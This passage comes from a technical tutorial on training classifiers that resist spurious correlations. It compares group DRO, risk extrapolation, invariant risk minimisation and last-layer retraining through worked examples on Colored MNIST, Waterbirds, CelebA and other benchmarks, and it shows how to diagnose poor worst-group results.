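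The groups still have to break the spurious correlation. Jo and colleagues show that, for small shifts, the inner maximum adds roughly $\epsilon_g$ times the size of the loss gradient with respect to $z$, which discourages sensitivity to every feature, useful or spurious. When they applied the same kind of shift to the data without groups, worst-group accuracy was much lower at every radius they tried.

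One way to choose $\epsilon$ without shifted test data is to arrange each group's examples along a line so that similar ones are close together, hold out the 20% at one end and then the 20% at the other, and keep the $\epsilon$ that gives the best accuracy on the rarest group. The same split can also test whether a model is accurate on members of a small group that differ from those in its training data.

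### Checking a set of groups before training

These checks need attribute labels only for a sample of the data, as long as the sample contains enough of the rare combinations.

1. List the attributes that might be spurious. The people who collected the data may know of some, and one environment's mistakes on another can suggest more.
2. For each group, count the examples with each combination of label and attribute, and divide by the size of the group.
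3. Average these shares for many different mixtures. For a binary label and attribute, calculate $p_{11}p_{00} - p_{10}p_{01}$, where $p_{ya}$ is the share with label $y$ and attribute $a$. The correlation is zero where this number is zero. In the two-group example it is always 0.125, while in the CelebA partition it changes sign.
4. If there are several attributes, look for one mixture that brings this number close to zero for all of them. Then check that combinations of attributes do not predict the label either.
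5. If no mixture does this, divide the groups further by label and attribute, or use weights on individual examples.
6. For a mixture that does, count the examples in the rarest combination and calculate the effective number of examples. If three images carry a large part of the weight, collecting more of that kind will help more than changing the algorithm.
7. Train an ordinary model on that mixture and compare its held-out loss in each group. If the losses are about equal, group DRO should find a similar solution. If one group's loss is much higher, group DRO will move weight towards it and may bring the correlation back. Keeping the weights of the cancelling mixture fixed prevents this.

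## Choosing a method that goes beyond mixtures of the training environments

Grouping by label and attribute requires knowing the attribute. Otherwise, the environments may be the only groups available, and all of their mixtures may contain the same misleading correlation. But the strength of that correlation often varies across environments, and some methods use this variation to go beyond the conditions in the training data.

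In Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, while the digit's shape agrees 75% of the time in both. Take four times the first environment and subtract three times the second:

$$4(0.80) - 3(0.90) = 0.50, \qquad 4(0.75) - 3(0.75) = 0.75$$

Colour carries no information in this combination, and shape is as reliable as before. Such a weighted sum is called an affine combination, which means that its weights add up to one but some may be negative. An affine combination changes only the relationships that differ between the environments, and it can change them further than any mixture can.

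### Risk extrapolation

Krueger and colleagues build a training method on this idea in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*. Minimax risk extrapolation (MM-REx) keeps the objective of group DRO but lets the environment weights $\lambda_e$ fall to a chosen limit $\lambda_{\min}$, which may be negative:

$$\min_f \max_{\lambda} \sum_e \lambda_e R^e(f), \qquad \lambda_e \ge \lambda_{\min}, \quad \sum_e \lambda_e = 1$$

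The inner maximum has a simple form. With $m$ environments, each one first gets $\lambda_{\min}$, which leaves $1 - m\lambda_{\min}$ to distribute. The sum is largest when all of this goes to the environment with the highest risk:

$$(1 - m\lambda_{\min}) \max_e R^e(f) + \lambda_{\min} \sum_e R^e(f)$$

At $\lambda_{\min} = 0$, the second term vanishes and the objective reduces to group DRO. When $\lambda_{\min}$ is negative, the easier environments have negative weight, so training can lower the objective by raising their risks. This helps when an environment is easy because a spurious feature predicts well there.

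The table shows what MM-REx would learn in Colored MNIST, with the log loss and the same assumptions as in the earlier pen-and-paper calculation.

| $\lambda_{\min}$ | Weights on the 80% and 90% environments | Colour agreement in the combination | Colour coefficient | Test log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (group DRO) | 1 and 0 | 80% | 1.39 | 1.17 |
| −1 | 2 and −1 | 70% | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| −2 | 3 and −2 | 60% | 0.41 | 0.70 |
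| −3 | 4 and −3 | 50% | 0 | 0.56 |

Group DRO would need a real third environment with 70%, 60% or 50% agreement to match the last three rows. With a limit of −3, the predictor uses only the shape, and lowering the limit further changes nothing, by the same argument as for cancelling mixtures.

Krueger and colleagues prefer a simpler version, V-REx, which penalises the variance of the risks:

$$\min_f \sum_e R^e(f) + \beta\, \mathrm{Var}\big(R^1(f), \dots, R^m(f)\big)$$

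With $\beta = 0$ this is ERM on equally weighted environments, and a very large $\beta$ forces the risks to be equal. The negative weights are still there, though the formula hides them. In the gradient of the objective, environment $e$ has the factor

$$1 + \frac{2\beta}{m}\big(R^e(f) - \bar R(f)\big),$$

where $\bar R$ is the average risk. The factor is negative for any environment whose risk is far enough below the average. In Colored MNIST on paper, a $\beta$ of about 330 has the same effect as an agreement rate of 60%, and reaching 51% takes a $\beta$ of about 4,500. Krueger and colleagues found V-REx more stable than MM-REx, probably because its gradient changes smoothly as the risks become equal.

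Extrapolation magnifies sampling error, and these methods need more data the less the correlation varies between environments. If each environment has 25,000 examples, weights of 4 and −3 give an effective sample size of $25{,}000/(16+9) = 1{,}000$, compared with 50,000 for the pooled data. If the agreement rates were 85% and 90%, cancelling colour would take weights of 8 and −7, which would reduce the effective sample size to 221.

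An affine combination may also describe an impossible distribution. If the weights 4 and −3 were swapped, colour would agree with the label 120% of the time. Krueger and colleagues note that the combined risk can then stop being convex, in which case the convergence guarantee for group DRO no longer applies.

### One classifier for every environment

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, compares the best classifiers in different environments instead of the risks. It splits the predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which computes features from the input, and a classifier $w$, which turns those features into a prediction. The same classifier has to be optimal in every training environment:

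$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every } e$$

With the squared loss or the log loss, this means examples with the same features must have the same average label in every environment. A representation containing only the digit's shape meets the condition, because the best coefficient for shape is 1.10 in both environments. Adding colour violates it, because the best colour coefficient is 1.39 in one environment and 2.20 in the other. A representation that ignores the image also meets the condition, but its risk is higher, so the objective selects the shape.

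Solving this problem directly is hard because every constraint contains its own training problem. Arjovsky and colleagues show that a simpler alternative, penalising the distance between $w$ and the best classifier in each environment, gives a penalty that is discontinuous at the solution. If the representation shrinks a spurious feature almost to zero, the best classifier compensates by multiplying it by a very large number, so the penalty stays large until the feature disappears completely.

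Their practical version, IRMv1, fixes the classifier at the number 1 and trains the whole predictor $f$ with a gradient penalty:

$$\min_f \sum_e \left[ R^e(f) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R^e(w f)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

The derivative shows whether multiplying all the predictor's scores by a number slightly above or below 1 would lower the risk in that environment. It is zero in every environment if the scores have the right overall scale in each.

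The regression example shows how much can depend on the choice between IRM and REx. There, $X_1$ causes the label $Y$, $Y$ causes the spurious feature $X_2$, and the noise variance $s$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. For a linear predictor $a_1X_1 + a_2X_2$ with the squared loss, the derivative in IRMv1 is zero when

$$s\big[(a_1+a_2)^2 + a_2^2 - a_1 - 2a_2\big] + a_2^2 = 0.$$

This can hold for both values of $s$ only if $a_2 = 0$, and then $a_1$ must be 0 or 1. The risk is lower at $a_1 = 1$, so with a strong enough penalty IRMv1 learns the invariant predictor exactly. Group DRO gave $X_2$ a coefficient between 0.909 and 0.952 in this example, depending on the baseline.

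### Results on Colored MNIST

Both methods make little use of colour when applied to the actual images. The greyscale model is an ordinary network given images without colour.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 71.5% ± 1.0 | 68.7% ± 0.9 |
| IRM | 70.8% ± 0.9 | 66.9% ± 2.5 |
| MM-REx | 72.4% ± 1.8 | 66.1% ± 1.5 |
| Greyscale model | 73.5% ± 0.2 | 73.0% ± 0.4 |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

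ERM reached 17.1% on the same test and group DRO reached 22.3%. By the rough estimate used earlier for those two networks, the V-REx network follows the shape in about 90% of the cases where colour and shape disagree. V-REx, IRM and MM-REx differ too little to rank, given the spread in each method's results.

These accuracies depend on settings that nobody could have chosen without the test environment. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella et al., 2021) reports that the original IRM experiment tried random settings and kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy over the training and test environments, while the settings for ERM were arbitrary. Both versions of REx used the IRM settings.

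Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 random settings and the squared loss. IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss than ERM across those settings. But the network with the best IRMv1 training objective did notably worse on the test than always predicting zero, which is halfway between the two labels. The experiment shows that a network can learn from two environments to ignore colour, but it doesn't provide a reliable way to pick that network.

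The timing of the penalty also matters a great deal. Krueger and colleagues got the best results by raising it sharply after about 100 passes through the data. Before then, the network has learned no useful features, and the penalty pushes it towards a constant prediction. If the penalty is raised too late, the network has already memorised the training data, so the losses are small and neither penalty has much effect. Krueger and colleagues suggest raising it when training accuracy starts to exceed accuracy on held-out data from the same environments. This rule needs no test data, but they found it by looking at Colored MNIST runs and had not tested it on another task.

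### When the gradient penalty misses a spurious feature

Kamath and colleagues found a version of Colored MNIST where IRMv1 relies on colour more than ERM does. In this version, shape agrees with the label 90% of the time, and colour agrees 80% of the time in one environment and 75% in the other. They analyse it with the squared loss, labels of $+1$ and $-1$, and unlimited data.

Let $u$ be the predictor's score when shape and colour both point to $+1$, and $v$ its score when shape points to $+1$ and colour to $-1$. For predictors that treat the two labels symmetrically, the derivative is zero in both environments when

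$$0.9u^2 + 0.1v^2 = 0.9u - 0.1v \quad\text{and}\quad 0.8(u^2 - v^2) = u - v.$$

The second equation holds if $u = v$, which means that the predictor ignores colour. But it also holds if $u + v = 1.25$, which gives the predictor in the last row of the table.

| Predictor | Score, clues agree ($u$) | Score, clues disagree ($v$) | Test loss, colour agreement 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
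| IRM, full constraint | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| IRM, gradient condition only | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

The last predictor has a lower training loss than the invariant one, so IRMv1 with a strong penalty selects it. Adding environments doesn't help as long as colour agrees with the label more than 72% of the time in each. Raising the penalty makes the result worse because it moves the solution from the ERM predictor towards the one in the last row.

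All three predictors choose the label that the shape suggests, so the problem affects their scores but not their accuracy, which is 90% in every environment. The problem also does not arise in the original Colored MNIST, where the shape is 75% reliable. Repeating the algebra for other levels of label noise shows that the extra solutions exist only if the shape is at least 85% reliable. Kamath and colleagues found that networks trained on images of the new version had about the same test loss with IRMv1 as with ERM, so IRMv1 lost its advantage.

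The full constraint would have prevented this mistake, because in this problem any two different environments are enough to rule out colour. Arjovsky and colleagues had already left open whether using a linear classifier could allow non-invariant predictors. Comparing the labels of examples with the same score across environments can reveal such a predictor after training. For the last predictor in the table, 69% of examples with a score of 0.29 have the label $+1$ in the first environment, compared with 75% in the second. The gradient penalty does not detect this difference because opposite errors at other scores offset it.

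Such a comparison needs to allow for small differences in the observed frequencies, because sampling error alone produces them. Kamath and colleagues show that requiring exact invariance despite this error can leave only the zero predictor. A moderate penalty is safer than a very large one when data are limited.

### Environments with different amounts of noise

REx can fail badly if the label is noisier in one environment than in another. In the regression example, a linear predictor has the same risk for both values of $s$ only if $(1-a_1-a_2)^2 + (1-a_2)^2 = 0$, which requires $a_1 = 0$ and $a_2 = 1$. REx with a large penalty therefore predicts from the spurious feature alone. Even with $\lambda_{\min} = -3$, MM-REx extrapolates in the wrong direction, to $s = 50$, and gives $X_2$ a coefficient of 0.980. This is larger than the coefficient from group DRO because the environment with the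 higher risk is again the one with the stronger spurious correlation.

Krueger and colleagues report this weakness themselves, after testing REx on larger versions of the example with ten causes and ten effects of the label. When the label noise varied and the model could observe every feature directly, the mean squared error of the coefficients on the effects was 19.15 for REx and 0.10 for IRM. The coefficients on the causes stayed close to correct, with an error of 0.04, although the two-feature calculation would not predict this. When only the noise in the effects varied, both methods had errors below 0.01.

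Subtracting the label variance from each risk did not solve the problem in their experiments. The two-feature example shows why. The invariant predictor has a risk of $s$ and the label variance is $2s$, so its adjusted risk still differs between environments. Among the predictors with equal adjusted risks, the two with the lowest total risk are $a_1 = 0$ and $a_1 = 2$, both with $a_2 = 0$, and neither is better than predicting zero. Subtracting $s$ instead would lead REx to the invariant predictor, but $s$ is the variance of the label noise, which is usually unknown.

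Krueger and colleagues reply that REx assumes a fixed relation between the label and its causes, including the noise, and that this is not too restrictive in practice. REx also did better than IRM and ERM in their tests on two simulated robot-control tasks with added spurious features, where the noise varies naturally.

IRM tolerates noise that leaves the average label unchanged, as in the regression example, but it can fail when class labels are wrong. In the earlier example of two hospitals, the northern hospital's wrong labels make both the signs of disease and the scanner's mark less reliable there than at the southern hospital, so the full IRM constraint would reject both features and leave a constant prediction. REx would favour the mark, because its error rate differs by 12 points between the hospitals, while the error rate of the signs differs by 24. Correcting a sample of the labels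 would help more here than switching between the two methods.

### How many environments are enough

Two environments are enough for Colored MNIST because it has one spurious feature. With several spurious features, their changes between environments can offset each other. Suppose two spurious measurements both have a variance of 1. For label $+1$, their averages are 2 and 1 in the first environment and 1 and 2 in the second, and for label $-1$ the signs are reversed. Each measurement is more informative in one environment than in the other, but for label $+1$ their sum has an average of 3 and a variance of 2 in both. A predictor that uses the sum can satisfy the IRM constraint and have equal risks, but it will fail if the signs of both measurements reverse in a new environment.

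Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) generalize this in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. They assume normally distributed features, unlimited data, and an input that is a linear function of the features. IRM with a linear representation then recovers the invariant predictor if there are more environments than spurious dimensions, apart from rare coincidences. If there are only as many environments as spurious dimensions, or fewer, some predictor that uses spurious features meets the constraint and has a lower training risk than the invariant one, so IRM will choose such a predictor. If the spurious features are informative enough, one of these predictors ignores the invariant features entirely.

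Arjovsky and colleagues had earlier proved a guarantee that requires slightly more environments. With 10 invariant and 100 spurious dimensions, it requires more than 110, while the later result requires 101. REx has a comparable guarantee for linear models. If the environments include three different interventions on every input variable, equal risks identify the causes of the label. Few real datasets have close to this many environments or interventions.

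The requirement is much weaker in some other problems. Kamath and colleagues prove that almost any two environments are enough for the full constraint if there are finitely many possible inputs and labels and the environments vary regularly enough with some underlying parameter. There, a predictor cannot mix spurious features in arbitrary proportions to get a combination that happens to be stable. For images or medical measurements, it is more cautious to assume that each new environment removes at most one spurious direction.

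A method that finds all the invariant predictors may still have to select one. Kamath and colleagues construct a case in which two features each have a stable relation to the label, but a predictor that uses both is not invariant. The predictor that uses the first feature has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, while the one that uses the second has a slightly lower loss in the training environments but a loss of up to 0.50 in others. IRM selects the second predictor because it compares the two only by their training losses.

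### Inputs unlike any in training

For nonlinear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that seems invariant in training but fails elsewhere. It uses only the invariant features when an input's spurious features resemble those in the training data, and otherwise behaves like the ERM predictor. Almost no training examples produce the ERM behavior, so the gradient penalty is close to zero. Both the penalty and the chance of noticing the problem in a sample shrink exponentially with the number of spurious dimensions.

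In a test environment far from the training environments, nearly every input falls into the second category. If the spurious correlations there are also reversed and strong enough, the predictor gets more than about 97% of the labels wrong. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that the same construction defeats REx and several other variants.

This proves that the penalised objectives permit such a predictor, but not that gradient training would find it. The construction also needs test inputs unlike those in training. In Colored MNIST, red and green versions of every digit occur in both training environments and only their proportions change in the test, so a predictor has no separate region in which it could go back to using colour. It makes sense to check whether new inputs fall within the range of the training data before relying on IRM or REx. If a scanner at a new hospital produces images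 unlike any of the old ones, equal performance at the old hospitals is little evidence of how well the predictor will work at the new one.

### A theorem in favour of ERM

Rosenfeld and colleagues also cite their own 2021 result that ERM remains optimal for both interpolation and extrapolation in a linear setting. This seems to conflict with Colored MNIST, where ERM extrapolated far worse than REx.

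The theorem is about a repeated game. In each round, the learner picks a predictor, and an adversary responds with a new distribution made by reweighting the training environments. The weights can be negative, which allows extrapolation. The learner then sees this distribution and can train on it too. The learner's score is its total loss over all rounds minus that of the best single predictor in hindsight. ERM is minimax optimal in this game, meaning that no other method has a substantially better guarantee against the worst possible adversary.

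Colored MNIST has only one round, so the learner can't retrain. If the reversed environment were added to the training data at the same size as the other two, colour would agree with the label in $(80 + 90 + 10)/3 = 60\%$ of the images. ERM would then rely on shape, which is right 75% of the time. That first failure makes little difference to the total in a long game, but it matters a great deal to someone who has to deploy a model before seeing any data from the new environment.

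A minimax guarantee also concerns the hardest case, so another method can do better when the problem has a helpful structure. In Colored MNIST, shape is equally reliable in every environment, and REx uses this. The theorem is still a reason for caution when nobody can say why a feature should remain stable.

### Matching the method to the environments

If the correlation reverses in at least one training environment, a mixture can often cancel it, and extrapolation is an unnecessary risk. With 25,000 examples in each environment, the earlier weights of 0.6 and 0.4 for environments with 30% and 80% agreement give an effective sample size of about 48,000. Extrapolating from environments with 80% and 90% agreement gives only 1,000. Group DRO can find the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 if the invariant predictor is about equally good in both environments. Otherwise, one can set them by hand.

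If the correlation varies but never reverses, the choice between IRM and REx depends on what else differs between the environments. IRM is the safer choice when a numerical label has more random noise in some environments than in others. V-REx is better when the mix of inputs changes. Krueger and colleagues made versions of Colored MNIST in which the two training environments contained very different proportions of classes, digits or shades of colour. With the most uneven proportions, none of 340 randomly chosen settings for IRM beat guessing. V-REx beat guessing in 2.0% to 23.7% of its runs, depending on the version of the dataset, so even V-REx would have been hard to tune.

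Methods that only make the features look alike in every environment are a poor substitute. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which half the labels are positive in one environment and 90% in another. Forcing the feature distributions to match also forces the prediction distributions to match, even though the label distributions differ. In this example, ordinary training on the first environment would have worked in the second.

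The comparison should always include an ordinary ERM model, since V-REx, IRM and ERM score about the same on the usual domain-generalisation benchmarks. Accuracy on a held-out training environment isn't enough to choose between them. In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label more accurately than shape in every training environment, so this test would favour the model that uses colour. It is better to combine accuracy with the earlier check of label frequencies among examples with equal scores.

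If the correlation is equally strong in every environment, none of these methods can detect that it is spurious. Suppose colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in both environments, and everything else is the same. Every affine combination of the environments also has 85% agreement, each predictor has the same risk in both, and the best colour coefficient is 1.73 in both. Group DRO, REx and IRM therefore all learn the same predictor as ERM. These data don't show whether colour predicts the label in general or only because of how someone collected the images.

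A small labelled sample from outside the training environments can be enough to identify colour as the problem. Among 50 images from a place where colour is uninformative, colour would agree with the label about 25 times, instead of the 43 or so expected from the training environments. Fifty images are too few to be given most of the weight in training. But once colour is known to be the problem, the original images can be grouped by label and colour, and group DRO can then remove the correlation.

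## Reading the test results and finding the cause of a bad one

Three accuracy scores help explain a poor result from group DRO: one on the worst group's training examples, one on held-out examples from the same group, and one in an unseen environment.

| Worst group, training examples | Worst group, held-out examples | Unseen environment | Usual cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Usually low | The network memorised the group |
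| High | High | Low | Every mixture of the training groups kept the spurious feature |
| Low | Low | Usually low | Noise or difficulty took the weight |

### High in training, low on held-out examples

In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues trained networks on Waterbirds, CelebA and MNLI until the networks fitted nearly all the training data. They then repeated the training, either with a much stronger penalty on large parameters or stopping early. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

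| | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, standard | 99.9% | 41.1% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 14.2% | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |
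| MNLI, standard | 99.9% | 65.7% | 99.0% | 66.4% |
| MNLI, early stopping | 78.6% | 66.0% | 83.3% | 77.7% |

With standard training, the worst group's training accuracy is close to 100% on all three datasets, but its test accuracy is far lower. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO does no better than ERM once both fit the training data. Their results on CelebA and MNLI support this, but on Waterbirds group DRO's worst-group test accuracy was 17 points higher. This may be because the environment weights still affect training before the losses become small.

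A network with zero loss on every example minimises every weighted average of the group losses at once, so changing the weights gives it no reason to change. The log loss never quite reaches zero, but the effect is similar. Let $m$ be the log-odds that the network gives to the correct label of some example. When $m$ is large, the loss is about $e^{-m}$, and multiplying the example's weight by ten gives

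$$10\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-2.3)}.$$

Multiplying an example's weight by ten therefore has the same effect as lowering its log-odds by 2.3. This matters a lot when typical log-odds are around 1, but very little when they are around 30. Training keeps raising the log-odds long after every prediction is correct. The environment weights also barely change, because the differences between the groups' losses are tiny.

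Stronger regularisation prevents the network from fitting every training example, so the objective determines which examples it gets wrong. Under ERM, errors in a rare group add little to the average loss, and the network makes most of its errors there. This is why the strong penalty lowered ERM's worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 21.3%, while it raised group DRO's from 76.9% to 84.6%. Regularisation helps the rare group only when the objective gives that group enough weight.

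The penalty may need to be far stronger than usual. Sagawa and colleagues multiplied the standard penalty by 10,000 for Waterbirds and by 1,000 for CelebA. On MNLI, a stronger penalty did not help but early stopping did, so it makes sense to try both.

Regularisation also leaves some of the gap between training and test accuracy. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, group DRO's accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. Adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size, raised worst-group test accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy by only 1.1 points. On Waterbirds, $C=2$ balanced the groups, while $C=4$ improved accuracy on the small groups at the expense of the large ones.

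### Why larger networks can do worse

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) varied model size directly in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. They gave each group a fixed weight inversely proportional to its number of examples, so their results concern reweighting in general, not group DRO in particular.

On CelebA, the smallest network correctly classified 87.6% of the worst group's training images and 74.4% of its test images. Networks large enough to fit all the training images got less than 40% of that group's test images right. On Waterbirds, a small model reached 73.4% test accuracy on the worst group, while models that fitted the training data reached 57.6% at best. Average accuracy improved with size on both datasets, so anyone looking only at the average would have chosen a large model.

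Their explanation is that training favours solutions that memorise few examples. In Waterbirds, 240 of the 4,795 training images have a misleading background, and a classifier that follows the background has to memorise those 240 to fit the data. If a classifier that looks only at the bird were right 90% of the time, it would have to memorise about 480 images, so following the background requires less memorisation. Giving the 240 images more weight does not change how many images either classifier has to memorise.

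Removing images until each of the four groups has 56 changes how many each classifier must memorise. A background classifier would have to memorise 112 of the remaining 224 images, and a bird classifier only about 22. Sagawa and colleagues found that a large model trained on a subset like this, with less than 5% of the data, did about as well as a small model trained on all of it, both on average and on the worst group.

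They also tested the explanation on synthetic data with 3,000 examples, where the spurious features were much less noisy than the genuine ones and agreed with the label 90% of the time. The best small model had a worst-group accuracy of 71.5%, while very large models levelled off at about 45%. Large models were no longer at a disadvantage when the majority and minority groups were equally large, or when noise replaced the spurious signal.

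### A theorem about fitting every example

Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove that memorisation can make a spurious feature impossible to avoid, even when the training data contain enough information to avoid it. In their problem, the inputs in environment $e$ are

$$x = y\,(\mu_c + \theta_e\,\mu_s) + \text{noise},$$

where the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, $\mu_c$ is the direction of the genuine signal, and $\mu_s$ is the direction of the spurious one. The number $\theta_e$ gives the strength and sign of the spurious correlation. It is 1 in the first environment and can be anything from $-1$ to 1 in a new one. The inputs have many more dimensions than there are training examples.

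The coefficients of a linear classifier learned from such data are essentially a weighted sum of the training examples,

$$w = \sum_i \beta_i\, y_i\, x_i.$$

With so many dimensions, the noise in one example is almost perpendicular to the noise in any other. Whether the classifier fits example $i$ with some margin to spare then depends mostly on $\beta_i$, which has to be positive. But the coefficient on the spurious direction is

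$$\sum_{i \in \text{env. 1}} \beta_i \;+\; \theta_2 \sum_{i \in \text{env. 2}} \beta_i.$$

If the feature is uninformative in the second environment, $\theta_2$ is zero and only the first sum remains. That sum is positive for any classifier that fits the first environment. When the genuine signal is weak enough relative to the spurious one, the classifier is wrong at least half the time in some possible environment.

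With unlimited data, group DRO would solve this problem by putting its weight on the second environment, where the feature carries no information. Some classifier fits the data and ignores the feature, but no algorithm can reliably tell it apart from the others that fit. The theorem covers every method that fits the data with a margin, including REx. Wald and colleagues also give a two-stage algorithm that does not fit every example and, with probability at least 99%, achieves arbitrarily low error on suitable versions of the same problem.

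The theorem is less informative about data in which the correlation reverses. If the two environments are equally large and the margin is the widest the theorem allows, $\theta_2$ must be above about $-0.01$. When $\theta_2$ is clearly negative, positive $\beta_i$ can cancel the spurious direction. The theorem also covers only linear classifiers and particular signal strengths, so it doesn't prove that every large network will fail.

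### High on every known group, low in a new environment

Regularisation can't help if the network already does well on held-out examples from every training group. In 2021, Piratla and colleagues reported scores for both known groups and new environments. Their datasets include four from WILDS: CivilComments (toxic online comments), PovertyMap (wealth estimated from satellite images), FMoW (land use in satellite images) and Camelyon17 (tumours in tissue slides). The PovertyMap score is the correlation between predicted and actual wealth in the worst region. The Camelyon17 score is average accuracy, and the others are worst-group accuracies.

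| Dataset | Tested on | ERM | Group DRO | Common Gradient Descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Known groups | 61.2% | 85.0% | 88.9% |
| CelebA | Known groups | 45.2% | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| MNLI | Known groups | 69.0% | 76.6% | 76.1% |
| CivilComments | Known groups | 56.0% | 70.0% | 69.1% |
| PovertyMap | Known groups | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| PovertyMap | New environment | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
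| FMoW | New environment | 32.3% | 30.8% | 32.0% |
| Camelyon17 | New environment | 70.3% | 68.4% | 69.4% |

Group DRO beat ERM on the first four datasets, where each group combines a label with an attribute, and trailed on the other three, where the groups don't depend on the label. This matches the mixture calculations, but the differences on the last three datasets are small. On Camelyon17, group DRO was 1.9 points behind, but the spread between runs was more than 6 points for both methods. The FMoW gap of 1.5 points is larger than either method's spread, while the PovertyMap gap in the new environment is about equal to the spread. These scores are stronger evidence that group DRO didn't help in new environments than that it hurt.

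Common Gradient Descent, which favours groups whose training also helps the others, avoided most of group DRO's losses in new environments but did not beat ERM there. IRM, which was designed for unseen environments, had lower average scores than ERM in all three new environments.

Much of the improvement on known groups may come from giving rare groups more weight, rather than from adjusting the weights during training. On Waterbirds, Piratla and colleagues reached 86.9% with fixed weights, slightly more than with group DRO. In the 2019 experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, group DRO reached 91.4% and fixed weights 88.0%. On MNLI, fixed weights reached only 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ERM and 77.7% for group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that the fixed weights gave the rarest group too much weight and the others too little.

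A low score in a new environment does not prove that a spurious feature is responsible. Images from a new hospital might be blurrier, for example. One can test for reliance on the suspected feature by changing only that feature in held-out images from the known environments. If accuracy drops sharply, the network relies on the feature. If accuracy hardly changes, the low score at the new hospital comes from some other difference.

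### What last-layer retraining reveals

When a network relies on a spurious feature, it may have failed to learn the genuine one, or it may have learned both and given the spurious one too large a coefficient. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, separate these possibilities by retraining only the last layer, which combines the network's internal features into a prediction. Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting, works as follows:

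1. Train a network on all the training data with ERM.
2. Take held-out data with group labels and select equally many examples from each group, so that the attribute no longer predicts the label.
3. Discard the last layer and train a new one on the balanced examples, leaving the rest of the network unchanged.
4. Repeat this with ten different balanced selections and average the resulting coefficients.

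The new layer is trained with a penalty that favors coefficients of exactly zero, because the balanced set is often small compared with the number of features. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| | ERM | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| MNLI | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% |

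Everything below the last layer stays the same, so the ERM networks must already have contained the information needed for these scores. Kirichenko and colleagues found more direct evidence on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird at different rates. They tested each network on the usual images and on birds against a plain grey background.

| Background matches the bird in training | Worst-group accuracy, usual test images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
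|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

Even the network trained without exceptions could recognise the birds when the images had no background. Pretraining on a large collection of ordinary photographs had probably given these networks useful features for birds before they were trained on Waterbirds. But Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on images made of two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which served as the spurious feature, and the bottom half showed one of two classes that were harder to tell apart. When the halves always matched in training, the networks relied on the top half and got 0% accuracy on the worst group. With a new last layer, they could still classify the bottom half accurately when it showed digits or clothes, but not when it showed cars and trucks. When the halves matched in 99%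 of training images, a new last layer worked for all three.

Last-layer retraining can help diagnose a failure. If it brings the worst group's accuracy close to the average, the network had learned the genuine feature, but the original objective gave it too small a coefficient. If it doesn't, the network may lack the feature, or the balanced set used for retraining may be too small. Kirichenko and colleagues cite later work in which ERM's features were about as good as group DRO's, so group DRO seems to work mainly by changing how a network uses its features.

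The method still needs examples that break the correlation. Without them, it is impossible to build a balanced set, and a last layer trained on more of the original data would rely on the spurious feature again.

### Low even on the worst group's training examples

Low accuracy on the worst group's training examples means the network did not fit the group, despite the weight group DRO gave it. The labels may be wrong, the group may be hard for any model, or the regularisation may be too strong.

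When one group's training labels are wrong, test accuracy can be low in every group, with little gap between the average and the worst group. In an experiment by Piratla and colleagues with handwritten digits and one noisy group, group DRO's average test accuracy was only 0.1 points above its worst-group accuracy, and both were about 3 points below those of Common Gradient Descent. Training on the noisy group's errors had lowered accuracy in every group, and that group did not stand out because the test labels were correct. In the experiment with rotated digits, where the groups needed different rules, group DRO's average was about 10 points above its worst group.

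Correcting a sample of the labels by hand gives a clearer answer. Suppose 20% of a group's labels are wrong at random and the network has learned the right rule. Its predictions will match about 80% of the recorded labels but almost all of the corrected ones. If the network has memorised the errors instead, its predictions will match the recorded labels more often than the corrected ones.

If the labels are correct, one can train a separate network on the worst group alone, with the same regularisation. If that network fits its training examples well, either the group conflicts with the others or group DRO had not finished training. If it also fits them badly, one can weaken the regularisation and measure accuracy again. A rise on both training and held-out examples means the regularisation was too strong, while a rise on training examples alone means the network has started to memorise them.

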